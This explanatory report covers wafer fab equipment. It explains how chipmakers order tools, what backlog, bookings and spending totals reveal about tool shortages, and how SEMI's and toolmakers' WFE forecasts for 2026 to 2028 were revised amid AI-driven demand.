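# Wafer fab equipment spending, orders and backlog as signs of a tool shortage

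## How chip-making tools are ordered and what a shortage of them means

Wafer fab equipment (WFE) means the machines, called tools, that process silicon wafers in a chip factory, or fab. The term also refers to chipmakers' yearly spending on these tools. Chipmakers buy them from a small group of specialised suppliers, often long before the tools are due to run. A fab can produce only as many wafers as its tools can process, so chip output grows more slowly if suppliers cannot deliver tools as fast as chipmakers want to expand. No company publishes a direct measure of such a shortage, so outsiders infer it from the spending, orders, backlog, down payments, delivery times and prices that companies report for other purposes.

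The AI boom of 2025 and 2026 made the inference more valuable. AI models run on accelerators, which are processors designed for neural-network arithmetic, and on high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips mounted beside the accelerator. On the American toolmaker Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), executives said that demand for advanced chips far exceeded supply and that most fabs for leading-edge logic and DRAM were running at full capacity. A full fab can increase output somewhat by raising its yield (the share of chips that work) or running its tools faster, but a large increase requires new tools. The company's customers had announced more than ten new fab projects in that quarter, and it expected leading-edge logic, DRAM and advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit) to make up about 80% of WFE growth in 2026 and 2027.

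### The tools and their makers

Chipmakers build a chip layer by layer and send each wafer through the same classes of tool many times.

- Deposition tools lay a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor on the wafer.
- Lithography tools project a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on top of the film.
- Etch tools remove the material that the patterned coating leaves exposed.
- Ion implanters shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts.
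- Polishing tools flatten the surface before the next layer. The trade name for the process is chemical mechanical planarisation, or CMP.
- Cleaning tools wash off particles and residues between steps.
- Metrology tools measure film thickness, line width and alignment, and inspection tools detect defects.

Every advanced wafer needs all of these tools, so a new production line that has its lithography scanners but not its etchers produces nothing. Economists use the term "binding constraint" for the one input that would raise output if it alone increased. It can be a fairly cheap tool, and it can change from one year to the next.

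Five companies supply most of the equipment. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography and is the only maker of scanners that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns. It sold 327 lithography systems in 2025, including 48 EUV systems, according to ASML's *Financial performance*, a chapter of its annual report. The American company Applied Materials has the broadest range, covering deposition, etch, implantation, polishing, metrology and inspection. Lam Research, also American, concentrates on etch and deposition but also sells cleaning tools. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes in deposition, etch and cleaning, and leads in the machines that coat wafers for lithography and develop the pattern afterwards. KLA, another American company, specialises in finding and measuring faults. Inspection and metrology tools and their servicing brought in 90% of its $12.2 billion revenue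 in the year to June 2025, according to KLA's *2025 Letter to Stockholders* (2025), and about 5% more came from specialised deposition and etch.

These companies' revenue includes more than sales of new tools. A quarter of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025 came from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already owned.

### From forecast to revenue

A tool passes through several stages between the chipmaker's first plan and the supplier's income statement, and each published figure captures a different stage.

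Ordering starts with a forecast. Applied Materials' largest customers tell it what they expect to need over the next eight quarters, and they extend the forecast as time passes. Some of these discussions in 2026 reached as far ahead as 2030. Forecasts help a supplier decide how many people to hire and how many parts to buy, but they do not appear in its financial accounts, and outsiders learn of them only when executives mention them.

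A purchase order follows, often under a volume purchase agreement that covers many systems, with discounts. The order counts as a booking once the supplier accepts it in writing. In its results for 2025, ASML (2026) defines net bookings as all system orders, plus adjustments for inflation, for which it has accepted written authorisations. The order also enters backlog, the value of accepted orders not yet delivered or recognised as revenue, and stays there until ASML records the sale. Remaining performance obligations, the accounting measure of contracted revenue still to be earned, follow different rules from backlog.

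Next, the supplier assigns the order a delivery slot in its production schedule. ASML is generally entitled to payment when the customer reserves a slot, when the system arrives, or both, with the rest due on final acceptance. Most of its contracts also require a down payment on systems to be shipped (ASML, 2025). Suppliers record payments they have not yet earned as deferred revenue, which ASML and Applied Materials list on their balance sheets as contract liabilities. ASML's contract liabilities were €19.4 billion at the end of 2025, up from €18.2 billion a year earlier. Applied Materials takes deposits only in some cases, and its contract liabilities were $3.3 billion in July 2026.

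An order with a slot may still not become a sale. ASML's contracts typically include penalties for cancellation. According to Applied Materials' *2025 annual report* (2025), its customers may delay delivery or cancel at any time before shipment, though they may face a penalty.

The next step is assembly. Applied Materials says that its manufacturing consists mainly of assembling, integrating and testing parts, some of which come from a single qualified supplier, so a missing part can delay a tool even when the factory has room to build it. Unfinished tools are counted in inventory as work in process. Applied Materials' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for the period to July 2026, shows work in process rising from $914 million to $1,191 million in nine months. The increase could mean that the factory is starting more tools, or that half-built tools are waiting for parts.

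The supplier then ships the finished tool and in most cases recognises revenue at shipment or delivery, when control passes to the customer. Lead time is the time from placing the order to delivery. After delivery, engineers must still install the tool, connect it to power, gas and vacuum lines, and show that it meets its specification before the customer accepts it. Applied Materials collects most of the price within a set number of days after shipment and typically collects the rest when the customer accepts the tool.

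Some sales do not follow the usual sequence. When Lam Research sells a tool in Japan, title does not pass until the customer accepts it. Until then, Lam Research keeps the shipped tool in its inventory at cost and excludes it from deferred revenue, which was $2.43 billion in June 2026 (Lam Research, 2026). ASML occasionally invoices a customer for a finished system and, at the customer's request, holds it for later shipment. Under certain conditions, control passes to the customer while ASML still has the system.

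| Stage | What happens | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The chipmaker shares its expected needs | In no account; sometimes in executives' remarks |
| Purchase order | The supplier accepts a written order | Bookings, backlog, remaining performance obligations |
| Delivery slot | The chipmaker reserves a place and may pay in advance | Billings (the value invoiced in a period), deferred revenue |
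| Assembly | The supplier builds and tests the tool | Inventory, as raw materials and work in process |
| Shipment or delivery | Control normally passes to the chipmaker | Revenue; the order leaves backlog |
| Installation and acceptance | The chipmaker confirms that the tool works | Final payment; revenue where the sale depends on acceptance |

Figures further down the table reflect older decisions. A quarter's revenue comes mostly from orders placed in earlier quarters, and those orders were based on even earlier forecasts.

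### What counts as a shortage

Tightness here means the degree to which buyers cannot get a tool when they want it at the going price. It depends on the gap between the date the buyer wants the tool and the date the supplier can provide it. Three other conditions often accompany tightness and are easily mistaken for it.

High demand does not by itself mean a shortage, because suppliers that expanded in time can fill a record volume of orders on schedule. Applied Materials' sales of semiconductor systems rose 27% in the year to its July 2026 quarter, and the company forecast a rise of 62% for the following quarter. Those figures are signs of very strong demand, but nearly all such revenue comes from tools that customers have received.

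High spending has the same weakness, because it counts only the tools chipmakers obtained, not those they wanted but could not get. In a severe shortage, spending can level off because suppliers are already shipping all they can make, while the backlog keeps growing.

A long manufacturing time does not by itself make a tool scarce, though mistaking it for scarcity is perhaps the most tempting error. If a tool always takes a year to build, chipmakers plan for that. A company whose new fab will be ready in eighteen months can order the tool six months from now and have it on time. If the lead time then stretches to eighteen months, the company must order immediately to avoid a delay. If it keeps to its old schedule, the tool will arrive six months late. An eighteen-month lead time is therefore evidence of tight supply only if chipmakers had planned for a shorter one.

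Whether tools are in shortage depends as much on when buyers want them as on how fast suppliers can deliver them. A chipmaker whose clean room is unfinished does not want the tool yet, so a late delivery may do it no harm. A supplier with more orders than it can fill may raise prices instead of letting the queue grow, in which case the shortage shows up in prices while delivery times hardly change. Shortages also vary by tool and over time. Etchers can be scarce while implanters are plentiful, and an industry total can hide both conditions.

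### The arithmetic of backlog

Backlog obeys a simple accounting identity:

closing backlog = opening backlog + orders − shipments − cancellations

Many companies report bookings after deducting cancellations, so subtracting cancellations again would count them twice.

Take a supplier that ships 100 a quarter and has a backlog of 200. The unit can be millions of dollars, or tools if all of them cost the same. If the supplier works through orders in the sequence in which they arrived, a new order waits for the 200 ahead of it, which takes two quarters. In general:

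wait for a new order = backlog ÷ shipments per quarter

Now let orders rise to 150 a quarter for a year, with no cancellations and no increase in shipments.

| Quarter | Opening backlog | Orders | Shipments | Closing backlog | Wait for a new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 250 | 2.5 quarters |
| 2 | 250 | 150 | 100 | 300 | 3 quarters |
| 3 | 300 | 150 | 100 | 350 | 3.5 quarters |
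| 4 | 350 | 150 | 100 | 400 | 4 quarters |

The backlog and waiting time both double during the year, but shipments, and therefore revenue, stay the same. Someone looking only at this supplier's sales would miss the change. If the supplier had been able to raise shipments to 150 immediately, sales would have risen by half, the backlog would not have grown, and the wait would have shortened.

The table doesn't show whether the supplier's tools have become scarce, because a backlog of 400 could result from either delays or early orders. Suppose a tool normally takes two quarters to build and deliver. The opening backlog of 200 is then the normal amount of work in hand, and the two quarters added during the year are delay, which hurts any buyer who had planned on the old lead time. If the new orders came instead from chipmakers booking early for fabs that will open in a year, every tool may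 still arrive on the date its buyer chose.

The example also assumes that shipments stay fixed, whereas real suppliers try hard to increase them. In 2026, Applied Materials was hiring and training staff so that it could double its quarterly output of systems by 2028. When capacity is growing, the wait for a new order will be shorter than today's backlog divided by today's shipments.

Uneven shipments also distort wait times estimated by dividing backlog by quarterly sales. ASML ended 2025 with a backlog of €38.8 billion. That equals 5.1 quarters of system sales at the pace of the fourth quarter, but 7.0 at the pace of the third, when the company delivered far less. The choice of quarter alone changes the apparent wait by almost half a year.

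The same accounts can be used to test the identity. ASML opened 2025 with a backlog of €35.9 billion, booked €28.0 billion of orders during the year and recorded €24.5 billion of system sales, which should have left €39.5 billion. It reported €0.7 billion less than that and does not reconcile the difference in its summary table. Part of the gap may come from how ASML separates systems from services. It sells installation, training and extended warranties in the same agreements as its machines, so some of its reported service revenue may also have passed through the backlog. Most of that revenue cannot have, because subtracting all of the year's sales, including services, would leave only €31.3 billion. Changes to existing orders or in exchange rates could also have contributed. The gap is under 2% of the closing backlog, so the identity holds closely over the year, but an outsider could still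 be wrong to attribute the whole gap to cancellations.

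## What wafer fab equipment spending totals measure

An annual spending total adds up what suppliers have invoiced or sold, so it captures orders late in the process that runs from forecast to revenue. Several organisations publish totals, and their figures for 2025 range from about $113 billion to $143 billion, mostly because they count different things.

### How organisations compile the totals

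The main statistical series comes from SEMI (2026), the trade association for makers of chip equipment and materials, and its Japanese counterpart, SEAJ. More than 95 equipment companies report their billings every month, according to SEAJ (2026). They send the data to an outside financial firm, and nobody else, including SEMI, sees any single company's figures. SEMI delivers the results about six weeks after each month ends, for seven regions and 22 categories of equipment, according to its *Equipment Related Forecast Definitions*. SEMI's data sheet *Equipment Market Data Subscription* (2022) puts coverage at 90% of suppliers, which could mean 90% of companies or 90% of sales.

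SEMI publishes two yearly totals on this basis. SEMI (2026) put total equipment sales, which include machines that test and package finished chips, at $135.1 billion for 2025. The WFE segment, which excludes testing and packaging equipment, came to $116.9 billion. In its July forecast, SEMI (2026) defines the segment as wafer processing, mask and reticle, and fab facilities equipment. A mask, or reticle, is the plate that holds the pattern a lithography tool projects, and fab facilities equipment serves the factory as a whole. WFE spending therefore includes some equipment that does not process wafers.

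SEMI also tracks spending from the chipmakers' side in its World Fab Forecast, which it says covers over 1,500 fabs. The forecast estimates what each project needs for construction and equipment. According to a SEMI text on the trade news site I-Connect007, this includes new equipment, refurbished equipment and equipment the chipmaker already has, whereas the supplier series tracks only new machines. One part of the database covers 404 facilities and lines that use 300mm wafers, the standard size for advanced chips. SEMI (2026) expected spending on them to grow 18% to $133 billion in 2026, which implies about $113 billion for 2025. A similar calculation from SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* gives about $7 billion for fabs that use the older 200mm size.

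Together the two make $120 billion, close to the WFE segment's $116.9 billion. SEMI benchmarks its fab database against the supplier data, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent sources would be. The fab figures are also estimates that can change later. In October 2025, SEMI (2025) put 300mm spending for that year at $107 billion, $6 billion below the level implied six months later.

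Toolmakers give their own market estimates, often as round numbers on earnings calls. Alpha Spread's *Tokyo Electron Ltd*, a summary of that company's results, mentions a projected market of $100 billion for 2024. A supplier can define the market to suit its business, so two companies' estimates may not cover the same machines.

Commercial research firms combine several kinds of evidence. TechInsights uses financial reports, call transcripts and direct feedback from suppliers, then reconciles the results with chipmakers' capital budgets, according to its *WFE by Application* (2025). The firms also count different things. Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) includes machines that thin and bond wafers, and treats service revenue separately. Counterpoint Research's *WFE Revenue Up 12% YoY in 2025* (2026) adds up toolmakers' revenue, and its figure for the five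 largest includes services. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* includes test equipment.

| Series | What it counts | 2025 total |
|---|---|---|
| SEMI, WFE segment | New wafer-processing, mask and fab facilities equipment | $116.9 billion |
| SEMI, total equipment | The WFE segment plus test, assembly and packaging equipment | $135.1 billion |
| SEMI, 300mm fabs | Equipment for 300mm fabs, including refurbished and transferred tools | About $113 billion (implied) |
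| Suppliers' own estimates | The market as each company defines it | Varies |
| Yole Group | Wafer fab equipment, including thinning and bonding; services separate | $129 billion |
| Counterpoint Research | Toolmakers' revenue, apparently with services | $143 billion |
| TechInsights | Chip-manufacturing equipment, including test | $136.2 billion |

Services probably explain most of the $26 billion gap between SEMI's WFE segment and Counterpoint Research's figure. Yole Group's earlier estimate for 2024 was $115 billion of equipment and $25 billion of service and support, according to DQIndia's *WFE market to hit $184 billion by 2030 for equipment and services*. TechInsights appears to leave services out. Its $27.5 billion figure for ASML is close to the dollar value of the company's €24.5 billion in system sales and far below that of its €32.7 billion in total revenue. TechInsights' total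 includes test equipment and is within 1% of SEMI's total for all equipment.

The series differ much less in growth than in level. In 2025, SEMI's WFE segment and Counterpoint Research's total both rose 12%, TechInsights' total rose 13% and SEMI's total for all equipment rose 15%. A forecaster can use any of them if the figures for both years come from the same series. Comparing SEMI's WFE figure for 2024 with Counterpoint Research's for 2025 would give growth of 38%, about three times what either organisation reported.

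### What chipmakers bought in 2024 and 2025

WFE sales were $104 billion in 2024, according to SEMI (2025), and $116.9 billion in 2025. SEMI's public forecasts do not list realised sales by type of chip, but they give growth rates that can be used to calculate the previous year's sales. For example, DRAM equipment sales of $38.8 billion after 39% growth imply sales of $27.9 billion the year before. The table uses the same calculation for the other types. Foundries make chips designed by other companies, logic chips include processors, and NAND is the flash memory used for storage.

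| WFE sales by chip type, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry and logic | 60.7 | 65.6 | +8% |
| DRAM | 19.5 | 27.9 | +43% |
| NAND | 9.6 | 10.6 | +10% |
| Remainder | 14.2 | 12.8 | −10% |
| Total | 104.0 | 116.9 | +12% |

DRAM accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. The split between DRAM and NAND is uncertain because the columns come from forecasts seven months apart. In mid-December 2025 SEMI still expected $22.5 billion for DRAM and $14.0 billion for NAND that year, against the $27.9 billion and $10.6 billion implied in July. Their total changed much less, from $36.5 billion to $38.5 billion, so SEMI may have reassigned some sales from NAND to DRAM. If it also revised its 2024 figures, the growth rates in the table are inaccurate. Equipment sales for memory as a whole grew by roughly a third.

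SEMI and SEAJ publish realised figures by region, though only for all equipment, with testing and packaging included.

| Total equipment billings, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 49.55 | 49.31 | 0% |
| Taiwan | 16.56 | 31.50 | +90% |
| South Korea | 20.47 | 25.75 | +26% |
| North America | 13.69 | 10.89 | −20% |
| Japan | 7.83 | 9.52 | +22% |
| Europe | 4.85 | 2.86 | −41% |
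| Rest of world | 4.19 | 5.23 | +25% |
| Total | 117.14 | 135.06 | +15% |

Taiwan's equipment purchases rose by $15 billion, mainly for advanced logic, while worldwide WFE sales for foundry and logic rose by only $5 billion. Part of the difference is equipment Taiwan bought for memory, testing and packaging. Falling purchases of logic tools elsewhere probably account for much of the rest, since North America and Europe together bought $4.8 billion less. The foundry and logic category covers both the most advanced processors and the cheap controllers in cars, so it can grow modestly even during a boom in AI chips.

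### Spending as the smallest of three quantities

A sale requires a chipmaker that wants the tool, a supplier that can ship it and a clean room with space for it. Clean rooms are the filtered halls in which tools must stand before anyone can use them. Whichever of the three runs out first limits what the industry records:

recorded spending ≈ the smallest of (tools wanted, tools suppliers can ship, tools clean rooms can hold)

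All three are values at current prices over the same period. The relation is approximate because a chipmaker can store a tool until its building is ready, and a supplier can ship from stock for a while.

Consider two invented markets that both record spending of $100 billion in the first year.

| $ billion | Market A, year 1 | Market A, year 2 | Market B, year 1 | Market B, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
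| Tools wanted | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| Suppliers can ship | 130 | 135 | 100 | 105 |
| Clean rooms can hold | 125 | 130 | 150 | 165 |
| Recorded spending | 100 | 120 | 100 | 105 |
| Wanted but not obtained | 0 | 0 | 40 | 55 |

Spending totals are the same in both markets in the first year, although buyers in Market B go without $40 billion of tools and buyers in Market A get everything they want. The second-year totals are misleading, because spending rises 20% in Market A, which has no shortage, and only 5% in Market B, where the shortage worsens. Spending would also stay flat if clean-room space were the limit, and faster tool deliveries would then not increase chip output.

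Combining different kinds of tool in one total can also hide a shortage of one kind. Suppose chipmakers want $60 billion of etchers and $40 billion of implanters, while suppliers can ship $40 billion of etchers and $60 billion of implanters. Supply and demand both total $100 billion, but recorded spending is only $80 billion because implanters cannot replace etchers. The smallest-of-three rule applies to each kind of tool at each site, so the industry total can be lower than any of the three industry-wide quantities.

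The 2025 total shows that chipmakers wanted at least $116.9 billion of WFE and that suppliers could ship that much. Successive totals can also show that suppliers had not reached a fixed limit on output. SEMI (2026) announced in December that billings for all equipment rose 45% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. They reached $48.84 billion, up from $40.53 billion in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). If suppliers had already been at their limit in the second quarter, they could not have billed 21% more in the third without raising prices steeply or running down their inventories. A shortage could still have been growing, because orders may have risen faster than billings.

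### Price and quantity

Wafer fab equipment spending is the price of each type of tool multiplied by the number sold, added up across all types. Only the number of tools adds capacity, and three things can raise the total without any more tools being sold.

Under value-based pricing, a supplier bases a tool's price on its worth to the customer rather than on what it costs to build. If a faster etcher saves a chipmaker $3 million, the supplier can add part of that sum to the price. Such an increase doesn't by itself show that tools are scarce.

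New generations of tools also tend to cost more than those they replace. ASML's system sales in 2025 averaged about €75 million per machine, across both EUV scanners and much cheaper models. When chipmakers buy a larger share of EUV scanners, the average rises, and total spending can grow even as the number of scanners falls.

Exchange rates affect the totals because they are in dollars and several of the largest suppliers are not American. TechInsights lists currency movements among the influences on the market in 2025. By its figures, ASML has a fifth of that market. If the euro rose by 5% against the dollar and ASML sold the same machines at the same euro prices, the world total would grow by about $1.4 billion, or 1%. A weaker yen would likewise reduce the dollar value of Japanese tools.

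To remove these effects, a forecaster divides spending by an index of each. In an invented example, spending rises from 100 to 120 in a year. Suppliers raise the prices of unchanged tools by 4%, a shift to costlier models raises the average price by 6%, and a weaker dollar adds 2%.

| Adjustment | Calculation | Result (year 1 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | – | 120.0 |
| Higher prices for unchanged tools | 120.0 ÷ 1.04 | 115.4 |
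| Shift to costlier models | 115.4 ÷ 1.06 | 108.9 |
| Weaker dollar | 108.9 ÷ 1.02 | 106.7 |
| More tool time needed per wafer | 106.7 ÷ 1.05 | 101.6 |

Spending has grown by 20%, but the number of tools bought has grown by less than 7%. The last row also accounts for the longer time each wafer spends on the tools, because newer chips go through more processing steps. If each wafer needs 5% more tool time, the tools bought in the second year can process less than 2% more wafers than those bought in the first.

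This last adjustment reflects a real trend. Counterpoint Research attributes the growth of the past decade partly to a rise in the equipment needed per wafer and partly to added wafer capacity. Yole Group forecasts that future growth will come mainly from more complex processes rather than broad demand for chips (van Gerven, 2026, *Wafer fab equipment market heads for $220B by 2031*). Higher spending per wafer can still produce better chips, so a forecaster estimating computing power must add back the improvement from the extra process steps.

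The second adjustment in the table can also remove too much, because it treats the whole premium on costlier models as if it bought nothing. If the new models process 6% more wafers an hour, the premium pays for added capacity and the forecaster should not remove it. Deciding how much of a price difference reflects better performance is the hardest part of the exercise, and it can't be done from a dollar total alone. Yole Group's subscribers can at least start from the unit shipments and average prices that its report gives alongside revenue.

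### Purchases in China

China bought 37% of all chip equipment in 2025, down from 42% in 2024. Narrower measures give somewhat lower shares. Yole Group puts China at 34.5% of WFE demand, and Counterpoint Research puts it at 32% of system sales by the five largest toolmakers, a figure that excludes the Chinese toolmakers that sell mostly at home. SEMI says the spending went to some advanced capacity and to mature nodes, which are older manufacturing processes suited to chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines. An etcher installed in a mature-node fab adds to the world total but isn't used to make accelerators or high-bandwidth memory.

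The world total can therefore be a poor guide to spending outside China. Chinese purchases were flat in 2025, which held growth in the world total to 15%, while spending outside China rose 27%, from $67.6 billion to $85.8 billion.

The distortion ran the other way in the third quarter of that year, when growth in China masked a decline elsewhere. Total billings rose 2% from the second quarter to $33.66 billion, which SEMI (2025) attributed to leading-edge logic, DRAM and packaging for AI, along with a notable rise in shipments to China. Evertiq's *Semiconductor equipment billings increased 11% YoY in 3Q25* (2025) shows Chinese purchases climbing from $11.36 billion to $14.56 billion. Billings outside China therefore fell by about 12%, with declines of 14% in South Korea and 6% in Taiwan. One weak quarter in a year of strong growth may reflect only the timing of deliveries.

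The effect can be larger for a single supplier. China provided over 40% of Tokyo Electron's revenue while spending on leading-edge chips was slowing, according to Alpha Spread. Such sales keep a toolmaker busy without any demand from AI.

A Chinese chipmaker that expects the United States and its allies to tighten export controls has a reason to buy tools before it needs them. Suppose Chinese companies need $40 billion of tools in each of two years but move $10 billion of the second year's purchases into the first. Spending in the rest of the world grows from $60 billion to $72 billion. The recorded total falls 7%, from $110 billion to $102 billion, even though spending outside China rises 20%. SEMI's regional figures combine tools bought early with tools for immediate use, so an outsider can only suspect such a shift when Chinese purchases surge shortly before new rules and drop afterwards.

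Subtracting China's spending from the total is a useful but crude first correction, because some Chinese spending goes to advanced capacity and some spending elsewhere goes to mature chips. Purchases for mature fabs can also delay AI chips if the tools share assembly lines or scarce parts with those for advanced fabs. Even an accurate subtraction would leave much spending that has little to do with AI. On an earnings call for the quarter to September 2024, Tokyo Electron's executives estimated that AI servers accounted for about 15% of WFE spending, with roughly half of that share going to high-bandwidth memory, according to AllMind's *TOELY Q2 2025 Earnings Call*. That 15% share of SEMI's 2024 total is about $16 billion, less than a third of what China spent on equipment of all kinds that year.

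## Spending forecasts and how far they were revised

Spending totals cover tools that suppliers have already sold, while forecasts estimate future sales. Publishers update their forecasts regularly, so an outsider can see how expectations changed. In December 2025, SEMI forecast WFE sales of $135.2 billion for 2027. By July 2026, it had raised that forecast by 30%, to about $175 billion.

### How forecasters arrive at a figure

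Forecasters combine lists of fab projects, reports from toolmakers, chipmakers' capital budgets and what customers tell suppliers about their plans.

SEMI's 300mm outlook starts from its fab database. Analysts estimate when each fab will open and add up the equipment needed by year. The June 2023 edition, described in SEMI's *Global 300mm Fab Equipment Spending Forecast to Reach Record $119 Billion* (2023), covered 369 facilities, including 53 that SEMI thought highly likely to start operating within four years. According to SEMI, the April 2026 edition included 198 updates and nine new projects from roughly the previous four months.

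This method depends heavily on dates. For example, a hypothetical fab might need $12 billion of tools, installed evenly over six quarters from January 2027. The forecast would put $8 billion in 2027 and $4 billion in 2028. If construction slips by six months, the 2027 figure falls to $4 billion and the 2028 figure rises to $8 billion, although the chipmaker still buys every tool. A project list also leaves out fabs that nobody has announced yet, so forecasts for distant years tend to be too low when a boom produces many new projects.

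SEMI publishes a forecast for all WFE each July and December, combining the fab database with billings statistics and input from the largest toolmakers. The toolmakers can see their own order books, which outsiders cannot, but they know less about orders that customers have yet to place.

Analysts can check spending forecasts against chipmakers' capital budgets. These budgets also cover land, buildings and power connections, so they must estimate the share that will go to tools. Budgets seldom extend far beyond the coming year, and a chipmaker may pay for a tool in a different year from the one in which the supplier records the sale.

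For later years, forecasters rely more on what customers tell suppliers. Ehsan (2026), in *Applied Materials Says Chip Demand Remains "Much Higher Than Supply"*, reports that Applied Materials was tracking more than 20 new fabs and line expansions due to increase output in 2027. On Lam Research's July 2026 earnings call, finance chief Doug Bettinger counted perhaps eight to ten new fabs that the company's bigger customers would open by the end of 2027 (StatementDog, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*).

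Lam Research also uses a rule of thumb based on AI demand. In 2025 it estimated that every $100 billion of data-centre investment leads to about $8 billion of WFE spending. By July 2026, Bettinger thought the figure was probably $1 billion or $2 billion higher. For an extra $300 billion of data-centre investment, the old ratio gives $24 billion of WFE spending and the new one gives $27 billion to $30 billion. A forecast made this way can therefore rise even if data-centre investment plans stay the same.

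### The interests of those who publish forecasts

SEMI represents the companies whose sales it forecasts, sells the detailed figures by subscription and lobbies on the industry's behalf. According to Shen, in *SEMI expects record US$137 billion in 300mm fab equipment spending in 2027*, SEMI's chief executive, Ajit Manocha, presented the March 2024 outlook as evidence that government investment in chipmaking is important. SEMI therefore has reasons to prefer high numbers, although its WFE forecasts since 2024 have been too low.

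Toolmakers have reasons to overestimate or underestimate WFE spending. A high forecast appeals to investors and encourages parts makers to expand. But Lam Research tells investors that it is growing faster than WFE spending, which is easier to show with a low estimate of the market. In 2025 its revenue outside its customer support business was $13.4 billion. That was 12.2% of the market by its own estimate of about $110 billion, but 11.5% by SEMI's figure of $116.9 billion. Executives may also prefer to start with a cautious forecast and raise it, because investors punish a missed target more than they reward an ambitious one.

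Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks. SEMI uses input from toolmakers, who all talk to the same few large chipmakers. If those chipmakers overstate their needs to secure delivery slots, every forecast will rise.

### SEMI's forecasts for 2026 to 2028

The table shows four editions of SEMI's 300mm outlook. The 2025 figure in the last row is implied by the growth rate for 2026.

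| 300mm fab equipment spending, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 102 | 119 | – | – |
| March 2024 | 116.5 | 130.5 | 137 | – |
| October 2025 | 107 | 116 | 120 | 138 |
| April 2026 | 113 | 133 | 151 | 155 |

SEMI's spending forecast for 2026 rose by 10%, fell by 11% and then rose by 15% over four editions. Its forecast for 2027 fell by 12% and then rose by 26%. The April 2026 figure for 2026 was only 2% above the one SEMI had published two years earlier. Much of the latest increase reversed an earlier cut, which a reader comparing only the last two editions would miss.

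The first increase came from China and had little to do with AI. In June 2023, SEMI expected China to spend $16.1 billion on 300mm equipment in 2026. By March 2024, it had raised that forecast by $14 billion, to about $30 billion, but had raised its world forecast by only $12 billion. The forecast for the rest of the world therefore fell slightly, from $103 billion to about $100 billion.

The latest increase is larger and covers every year. In October 2025, SEMI forecast spending of $374 billion over 2026 to 2028. Six months later, it forecast $439 billion for the same years, 17% more. The forecast for 2028 alone rose by $17 billion, so the higher spending expected in 2027 does not come at the expense of 2028, even though SEMI cut its growth forecast for that year from 15% to 3%.

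SEMI's forecasts for total WFE spending have risen overall, though it lowered some figures for the following year. The December 2024 figures come from SEMI (2024), and figures that SEMI did not state in dollars are calculated from the growth rates in its releases.

| WFE sales, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 98 | About 113 | – | – | – |
| December 2024 | 101 | 107.9 | 123 | – | – |
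| July 2025 | – | 110.8 | Just under 123 | – | – |
| December 2025 | 104 (actual) | 115.7 | 126.1 | 135.2 | – |
| July 2026 | – | 116.9 (actual) | 143.9 | 175.3 | 200 |

The revision for 2027 works out as follows:

143.9 × 1.218 = 175.3

175.3 ÷ 135.2 = 1.30, an increase of 30%, or $40 billion

The increase has two main causes of almost equal size. SEMI raised its growth forecast for 2026 from 9.0% to 23.1%, which lifts the 2027 figure by 13% because growth in 2027 starts from a higher base. It also raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 7.3% to 21.8%, which adds another 13.5%. A slightly higher outcome for 2025 adds the remaining 1%.

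Memory accounts for more than half of the $40 billion.

| WFE forecast for 2027, $ billion | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry and logic | 75.2 | 92.1 | +22% |
| DRAM | 27.9 | 49.4 | +77% |
| NAND | 16.9 | 18.2 | +8% |
| Remainder | 15.2 | 15.6 | +3% |
| Total | 135.2 | 175.3 | +30% |

The increase for DRAM may be overstated, because SEMI seems to have moved some 2025 sales from NAND to DRAM between the two forecasts. Combining DRAM and NAND avoids this problem and still gives an increase of 51%, from $44.8 billion to $67.6 billion. This breakdown is more useful than the total to a forecaster interested in AI, because high-bandwidth memory is made of DRAM.

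Sales since July suggest that even the newer forecast for 2026 is too low. SEMI expected sales of $165.9 billion for all equipment, including tools for testing and packaging. Billings in the first three quarters, calculated from figures in EconoTimes, were $125.9 billion. Fourth-quarter billings of $40 billion, 18% less than in the third quarter, would be enough to reach the forecast. If billings instead stay at the third-quarter level, the total for the year will be about $175 billion. WFE would then be roughly $151 billion, assuming its share of the total stays the same.

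SEMI has not yet published its next forecast. It presented its previous two year-end forecasts at the trade show SEMICON Japan, which takes place on 9–11 December in 2026.

### Toolmakers' estimates for 2026 and 2027

Lam Research updates its market estimates every quarter, so they show the change in more detail. StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* is a transcript of the January call, where Lam gave its first figure for 2026. JBizNews' *Lam Research Q3 2026 Earnings Call* gives the April figure, and EconoTimes' *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (2026) gives the October ones.

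| Lam Research's estimate of WFE spending | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | About $135 billion | – |
| April 2026 | $140 billion, possibly more | Growth, no figure |
| July 2026 | Low $150 billions | Growth, no figure |
| October 2026 | Mid $150 billions | Above $200 billion |

The estimate for 2026 rose by about 15% in nine months. From $155 billion, the middle of the October range, a market above $200 billion in 2027 would mean growth of at least 29%. In November, Applied Materials' chief executive, Gary Dickerson, similarly expected WFE to grow by more than 30% in 2027. Ehsan notes that the company did not detail the customer orders behind that expectation in its results.

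Both companies were more optimistic than SEMI had been in July, when it forecast 21.8% growth for 2027 and did not expect the market to reach $200 billion until 2028. SEMI had less recent information, but it also seems to revise its forecasts later. In January, Lam Research's estimates implied 23% growth in 2026, while SEMI had forecast 9% a month earlier. SEMI did not forecast 23% until July, and by then Lam Research's estimate implied well over 30%.

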